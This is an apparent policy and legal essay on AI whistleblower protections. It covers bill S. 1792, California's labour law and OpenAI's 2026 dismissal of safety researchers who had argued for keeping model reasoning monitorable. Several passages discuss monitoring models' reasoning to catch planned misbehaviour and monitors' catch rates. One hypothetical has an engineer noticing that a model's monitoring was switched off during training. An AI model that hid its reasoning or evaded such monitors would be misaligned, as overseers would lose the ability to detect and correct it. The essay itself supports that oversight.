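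The dedicated office or hotline that LawAI recommended would be another safeguard, especially if the law protected only reports made there. In 2025 LawAI suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as a natural choice. S. 1792 creates no such office. It would let an employee report to many agencies or any of the 535 voting members of Congress, which helps if the first official she contacts is not interested. But most of these recipients have no particular expertise in AI, and the bill sets no rules for storing what she sends. It can be a crime for federal officials to leak trade secrets, but the Constitution protects members of Congress from being sued for what they say in debate.

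### Should the bill go further?

Sayidali and colleagues consider S. 1792 the strongest of the federal proposals, but they argue that it does not address all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. They identify three gaps and believe Congress could close each with a tool from another federal whistleblower law. Their model is finance, where Congress passed one set of protections after the Enron accounting scandal and another after the 2008 financial crisis. The SEC later acted against the methods companies used to buy silence. They want lawmakers to write equally specific rules for AI before a disaster, since the AI industry's methods are already well known.

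S. 1792 lacks some of the SEC's strongest tools. It voids an unlawful waiver, but no agency could fine a company for writing one. It also does not require employers to tell staff about their rights, whereas SB 53 requires this for covered employees. A company could therefore keep using an overbroad confidentiality agreement, as an employer in Britain can.

Legal 500 notes that the bill offers no financial rewards. By contrast, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. Rewards could matter at AI companies because a researcher's shares may lose value if her warning is true and becomes public, and none of the bill's remedies would compensate her for that loss. But the SEC pays its awards from penalties it collects from lawbreakers. When an AI company has endangered people without breaking a law, there is no penalty to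 fund a reward, so Congress would have to find the money elsewhere.

The bill's modest provisions have helped it politically. Bullock and Arnold argue that it costs companies almost nothing, because they can comply by not retaliating against whistleblowers. In June 2025 they thought it as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. Adding fines and rewards would probably attract more opposition.

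### Progress in Congress

The bill was referred to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in favour of the bill. A year after the bill was introduced, BillTrack50 listed three Republican and four Democratic senators as sponsors, but the committee referral was still the last action listed.

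To get around the delay, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for extending protection to contractors, though the 2025 bill already covered them. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. His attempt does not seem to have succeeded, since Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November.

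U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a rival House discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, contained a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws on how companies develop models. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* calls this perhaps the most controversial part, because critics believe it would stop states from passing stronger safety rules.

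The sponsors later split the 269-page draft into separate bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, and Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a possible December vote on a combined package. It is unclear which bill now contains the whistleblower section. Trahan's office told Saxena that the package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. If the replaced laws include SB 53's whistleblower rules, staff in California could lose those protections and would depend on whatever Congress passed instead.

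This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If S. 1792 has not passed by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### A departing employee with an agreement to sign

The bill forbids retaliation for a protected report. In April 2024, OpenAI was still telling all departing staff to sign a release or lose their vested equity, whether or not they had reported anything. Even if the bill had been law then, OpenAI could still have threatened the equity of a researcher who had never made a report and asked her never to criticise the company.

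She would have been better protected if she had wanted to report a danger to a senator after leaving. The release could not have taken away her protection for that report, so she would not have needed to work out whether its scattered exceptions applied. If OpenAI had then cancelled her units because of the report, she could have complained to the Department of Labor and eventually taken her case to a jury, whatever the release said about arbitration.

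The release also waived claims for past retaliation. Read literally, the bill would have voided that waiver too, but courts interpreting other employment laws have often let people settle past claims for money. A judge might have treated this waiver the same way, though OpenAI would have had to explain what it had paid her for the settlement, since she already owned the equity.

If she had wanted to publish an article about OpenAI's safety testing, the bill would not have helped her. The non-disparagement clause would still have applied, and OpenAI could still have taken her to a private arbitrator to enforce it.

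## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI's exit agreements put pressure on people who were already leaving. In autumn 2026 the company used a more ordinary tool, its internal policies on sensitive information, to dismiss three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals became public on 1 October. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules. The researchers say the stated reasons were a pretext and that they were dismissed for their work on safety.

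### The leak investigation

All three had argued for keeping models' reasoning visible to humans. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch a model that is planning something it shouldn't. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged developers to preserve this ability, often called monitorability.

In summer 2026 some AI company staff discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal by August. Balesni says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He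 also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with him.

Greenblatt soon had a second role, as a contractor helping METR read the records for its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had allowed that investigation, and Korbak, who was on OpenAI's side of it, says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

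On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies that he leaked confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any with outsiders.

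California limits when employers can demand employees' private messages. Section 980 of the Labor Code allows it if the employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to a misconduct investigation and uses them only for that purpose. OpenAI's request may well have met these conditions, though the researchers could ask what made the company suspect each of them.

### What the researchers say OpenAI told them

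Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him which statements it objected to or when he had made them. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had also mentioned "unsanctioned channels", and he defended disappearing messages as a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

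Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and says he helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to the NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, published by KJZZ, he wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his explanation for the firings, that the three had put safety above the company's near-term interests.

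Wang also worked on safety at OpenAI, and she had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. She says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email, which had nothing to do with METR. In a post quoted by Financial Express, she replied that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that its IT staff had not removed her access when she asked, and that her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

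### OpenAI's account

OpenAI responded on 9 October with a note from its research leaders. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also described a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

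The research leaders denied that anyone was fired for raising safety concerns or speaking out. They wrote that staff argue about safety every day, often very critically, and that OpenAI would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They gave no details of the violations, because the company generally keeps employment matters private and did not expect a public exchange to resolve the dispute.

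While Korbak still worked at OpenAI, he posted that he was quite unhappy with much of what it did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company evidently tolerated his public criticism for a while, but that does not establish why it stopped trusting him.

### The researchers' letter

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and internal safety bodies. thezvi, the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, who also reviewed the exit agreements, reproduces its recommendations:

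- OpenAI must keep its September promise to embed third-party safety auditors, and must not use the dismissals as an excuse to end those partnerships.
- It must preserve the monitorability of frontier models.
- It must continue to support open dialogue between its own safety researchers and those outside.

They also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, so that nobody "has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak and Balesni had followed its norms at the time. OpenAI says its policies are clear. Both accounts could be partly right, since a rule against sending model designs outside the company can be clear while managers are still improvising the rules for dealing with METR.

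A research leader told OpenAI's staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI would have said so even if it did not mean it, and he regards clear rules on outside contact as an early test of its sincerity. OpenAI does not seem to have published such rules for its whole staff, although its November agreements with evaluators cover some conversations.

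No lawsuit or agency complaint by the researchers appears to be public as of late November 2026. They still have time to file, because California generally allows one year to complain to the Labor Commissioner and three years to sue under section 1102.5. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar announced he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency. No reply seems to be public. The California Attorney General's November suit is not based on the Labor Code.

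### Who has to prove what

An at-will employer can dismiss people without proving that they broke its confidentiality policy, so the researchers would have a retaliation claim only if they did something the law protects and it contributed to their dismissal. The result of such a case often depends on which side has to prove what.

In many American employment cases, courts use a test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court decision. The employee first presents some evidence of an unlawful motive, and the employer then gives a lawful reason for its decision. To win, the employee must prove that this reason is a pretext, which is very hard if the employer had a genuine complaint as well as an unlawful motive.

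Section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code sets an easier test for whistleblowers than the older one that some courts kept using until *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold PPG's paint in hardware stores, reported that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back. PPG later dismissed him, citing his poor sales. A federal judge applied the older test and rejected his claim because he had not shown that this reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that he did not need to show this and that courts must apply section 1102.6.

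Under that section, a case proceeds as follows:

1. The employee shows that she did something section 1102.5 protects, such as telling a manager about a suspected violation of law.
2. She shows that the employer punished her.
3. She shows that the protected act was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. She can succeed even if the employer also had legitimate reasons.
4. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if she had never made the report.

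Section 98.6 of the Labor Code helps with the third step. If the employer takes action against the employee within 90 days of the protected act, the law presumes retaliation until the employer rebuts it.

Suppose a jury accepts that a researcher's protected report contributed to her dismissal, but also thinks there is a 65% chance that OpenAI would have dismissed her over Signal alone. OpenAI would probably lose under section 1102.6. The law sets no percentage for clear and convincing evidence, but courts describe it as a high probability, and 65% falls short of that. The researcher would probably have lost under the older test, because she could not have proved that the complaint about Signal was a pretext.

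### Whether talking to METR was a protected disclosure

A claim by Korbak could fail at the first step, because METR is a private nonprofit and neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects reports to private outsiders. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to external AI safety organisations, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak solely for what he told METR, he would have no claim under section 1102.5, even if everything he said was true and useful.

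Section 1102.5 requires an internal investigator to be "another employee", and METR's researchers worked for METR. This would count against him if he argued that METR was in effect doing an internal investigation because OpenAI had invited it in and made him its contact. The invitation would be more useful as evidence that he had permission to talk to METR. That might undermine OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him, but it would not make the conversation a protected report.

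The researchers' complaints inside OpenAI are a more promising basis for a legal claim. Korbak says he warned internally that METR would not get enough access and that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni took his proposal to a board member and an executive. OpenAI could not defeat these claims merely by saying that its managers already knew about the problem. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's*, a 2023 case about a bar worker's unpaid wages, that section 1102.5 protects such reports too.

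But the content of the warnings may not qualify. A design that makes future models harder to monitor is not illegal in itself. The researchers would have to connect it to a suspected violation, such as a breach of a monitoring promise in the safety framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. If their jobs made them covered employees under SB 53, they could instead argue that they had reported a specific and substantial danger of losing control of a model. OpenAI would reply that a warning about designs still under discussion was too speculative.

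If one of these reports did qualify, the timing would help the researchers, since they were raising concerns in August and September. It would also help if colleagues had used disappearing messages for work and kept their jobs. The researchers could quote OpenAI's promise to forgive good-faith mistakes and ask why it had not forgiven theirs. OpenAI could respond that more than a thousand AI company employees, including Wang, signed a letter in July calling for a slowdown, and that it is not known to have dismissed any of the other signatories on its staff. If OpenAI proved that a researcher had passed on model designs, the trade secrets exception in section 1102.5(g) might remove protection from a report that otherwise qualified.

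Wang may also have a claim under sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, which forbid employers from controlling their employees' political activities. She had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. She would need evidence that OpenAI dismissed her for signing it, and no public evidence shows that it did.

### Two earlier disputes

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation into alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. Izmailov had also worked on that team before moving to reasoning research.

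According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He says he first removed sensitive material and that asking outsiders for comments this way was normal. He says he was really fired over a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He had shared the memo with members of the board, and he says the company gave him a formal warning for this. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

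In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed the senior safety executive who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. She doubted that the company could keep this material away from teenagers and thought its defences against child-exploitation content were too weak. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, not over her concerns, but she called the accusation completely false.

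Aschenbrenner knew which document OpenAI objected to, so he could argue publicly that it was harmless. Korbak and Balesni say they know only what kind of conduct the company complained about. The accusation against the executive did not involve confidential information, so a court would have to examine how she treated her colleague as well as what she said about the product. If she had reasonable cause to believe the launch would break a child-protection law, her internal warnings could have counted as protected reports. Aschenbrenner's memo probably did not disclose a violation of law, but the proposed federal bill would cover a security warning like his.

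A series of similar disputes at one company is a reason for suspicion. But outsiders mostly hear about dismissals that the employee contests, so they cannot tell how often OpenAI dismisses people for leaks that nobody disputes.

### What outsiders cannot determine

OpenAI has not said what information it believes the researchers mishandled, and this is the most important missing fact. The company may be unable to describe the information without revealing a secret, and a detailed accusation could expose it to a defamation claim. It would also have reason to stay silent if it had no good evidence. Mowshowitz suggests OpenAI may have learned from Aschenbrenner's case, in which telling the employee exactly what he had done made the company look worse.

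The researchers cannot easily supply the missing information either. They have not heard the full accusation, so they cannot rebut it, and they must still keep OpenAI's information confidential. The deleted Signal messages may have contained evidence for either side, but unless the recipient kept a copy, neither OpenAI nor the sender can show whether a message disclosed a secret.

Outsiders also do not know exactly what OpenAI's rules required in August, or how strictly it applied them to people who had not criticised it. OpenAI could have had good grounds for dismissing one researcher and a pretext for dismissing another, but its public statements treat all three as a group.

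Section 1198.5 of California's Labor Code would help the researchers find out more, because it lets former employees request copies of their personnel records. However, the employer can withhold records of an investigation into a possible crime, including the theft of trade secrets. In a lawsuit, the researchers could demand documents and question managers under oath. If they had agreed to arbitration, the public might still never see the answers.

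### Why evaluators need to talk to staff

A third-party evaluator can read test results and company records, but may not know which ones to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. After the dismissals, Korbak said that former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside organisations.

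The employer's worry is also reasonable, because an evaluator who examines several developers could carry one company's methods to another, even by accident. OpenAI had reason to fear spies too. The Free Press Journal reports that the authorities had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging the company's meeting rooms.

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's October arrangement, under which six METR researchers use company equipment and internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety.

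OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ, and Apollo's are the most fully described, partly because *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes them at length. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

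| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which staff may speak | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| What is off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property |
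| What the evaluator may publish | Its findings, with narrowly defined redactions that it can question publicly | Findings with confidential details redacted, but nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Suppose an OpenAI engineer notices that someone switched off a model's monitoring for a week during training. If she is not on the approved list, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing it with her, and her managers may learn that she approached Apollo. If she is on the list, Apollo can listen to her account, but it needs other evidence or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing what she said. When OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

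Requiring confirmation protects OpenAI from the publication of a mistaken rumour. Requiring the company's involvement before a conversation is harder to justify, because it discourages employees OpenAI did not choose from speaking. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company which selects the witnesses cannot call the assessment independent. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support the criticism. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

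The three dismissed researchers see the November terms as a retreat from the September promise. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Sam Altman's public commitment, and that nobody had a good answer.

Even Anthropic's more generous arrangement would not have resolved Balesni's main concern, which was model architecture, because Anthropic also withholds that from METR. A model's architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and it can also determine whether anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

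### Contract terms that would draw the line in advance

OpenAI and its staff could have avoided much of this dispute with an agreement that covered the following points before the investigation began:

- **Named people and purposes.** The agreement would list the evaluator's researchers and what staff may discuss with them. Greenblatt was both METR's contractor and the author of an industry proposal, so permission to discuss one project with him should not have left people guessing about the other.
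- **Permitted and prohibited information.** Staff could share test results, incidents, monitoring failures and their own opinions without asking. They could not share model weights, customer data or the details of an architecture. They could still say how a new architecture affects safety, for instance that monitors now catch 60% of planted misbehaviour instead of 90%, without explaining the design.
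- **A private channel that keeps records.** An outside custodian would store the messages and release them only for a defined investigation. Managers could not browse them, and nobody would need disappearing messages to keep a conversation private.
- **Quick answers to doubtful questions.** A named contact would reply in writing within two working days. Staff who followed the answer would not be in breach, and any new restriction would apply only to later conversations.
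- **Written reasons before dismissal.** The company would identify the rule, the information and the approximate date, and let the employee respond. Someone whose decisions the employee had not criticised would make the final decision.
- **An exception for public authorities.** The agreement would state that none of its limits apply to lawful reports to the government.

The company would also have to give up its right to dismiss an employee at will for a conversation that follows these rules. Otherwise it could comply with every term and still dismiss the employee without giving a reason. With that promise in the contract, an employee could sue for breach even though the law does not protect reports to METR. She would generally recover only her financial loss.

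OpenAI might object that written reasons would warn a real leaker or put secrets into another document. It could deal with this by suspending the employee's access while it investigates and giving her the reasons in confidence. Under such an agreement, OpenAI could still have dismissed Korbak if he had ignored an approved private channel and used Signal to pass on prohibited information. But it would first have had to tell him what that information was.
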